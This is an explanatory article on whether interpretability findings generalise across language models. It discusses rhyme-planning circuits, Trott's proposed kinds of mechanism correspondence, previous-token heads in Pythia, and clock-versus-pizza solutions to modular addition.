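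The original worked example was about Haiku, so none of this refutes it. The follow-ups strengthen its use as a counterexample to the idea that language models never look ahead, but they are evidence against the assumption that other models look ahead in the same way.

Other mechanisms have replicated better across models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for questions like the one about Dallas looks similar in Gemma 2 2B and Claude, despite their difference in size. Whether one worked example replicates in other models is therefore a poor guide to whether another will.

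### When do two models share a mechanism?

Interpretability researchers can test universality, which neuropsychologists have to assume before they can generalize from one patient. To test it, researchers first have to decide what would count as the same mechanism in two models. They can't identify it by a component's name. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the heads that track noun phrases to have the same numbers after retraining.

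In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms might correspond:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which these components appear |
| Positional | The layer they are in, or how deep it is relative to the whole model |
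| Relational | How they interact with other components |
| Configurational | Their place in the geometry of the model's weights or activity |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other correspondences are not required, but they make the claim more convincing.

For rhyme, the models share a general function, which is to use the first line to determine how the second ends, but their parts interact differently. In Gemma 3 27B, some heads copy the rhyme to the line break, where later computation uses it, while Llama 3.1 70B keeps relying on the first line's last word. The follow-up studies do not compare when these mechanisms develop during training. The table needs an extra row for this example because "positional" refers to layers, and much of the dispute about rhyme concerns positions in the text.

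Trott tested two of the correspondences on a very simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token. The Pythia family includes nine training runs with different random starting weights for each of several model sizes. In four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, such heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The layer where they formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it tended to be layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

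This study measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so it doesn't establish that they have the same function. It does compare copies of one model trained from different starting weights, which the work on couplets does not. Such copies are the closest equivalent of two healthy people. Gemma and Llama also differ in design and training data, so a difference between them doesn't show how much a mechanism varies when only the starting weights change.

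Researchers have a practical reason to want universality. Trott quotes a 2020 article in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a kind of periodic table of features shared by all models. Without such a table, they wrote, researchers may have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

### Clocks, pizzas and shuffled objects

Small networks take little compute to retrain, so researchers can compare many solutions to the same problem. A common problem is modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 7 is 3.

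In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock with 113 positions. It turns each number into an angle and then combines the angles. If the two numbers have angles *α* and *β*, the network can find their sum using identities such as

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

It does this for several sets of angles at once, each going around the circle at a different speed, and together they single out the right answer.

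Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended this idea to other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as all the ways of shuffling five objects. They concluded that networks consistently learn solutions from a single family that the researchers could describe completely. But the particular solutions a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

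Even the family may be broader than it looks. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks add angles in a different way. Instead of multiplying sines and cosines, they average the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of (*α* + *β*)/2, or exactly opposite, and its distance from the centre is

|cos((*α* − *β*)/2)|.

If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so that set of angles provides no information about the sum. A "pizza" network's output is therefore less certain for some pairs of numbers than for others, which is not true of a "clock" network. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both.

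Some networks seem to work differently only because researchers have explained them differently. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks that combine shuffles of five or six objects, and described a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had reported for the same kind of problem. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found structure that both explanations had missed, and combined the two explanations. For modular addition, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

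That argument doesn't remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues found. A pizza network still struggles with opposite points, so predicting a network's errors requires knowing which version it uses. Similarly, "the model gets the rhyme from the first line" is true of both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, but trying to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break will succeed in only one of them.

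The small networks also suggest a more useful kind of universality. Researchers may not be able to predict which solution a new model has learned, but with a list of known solutions they would know what to test for. The list for rhyme is short and probably incomplete, but it already gives them a reason to patch the last word and the line break separately in any new model, and to include prompts where the model has to prepare several words in advance.
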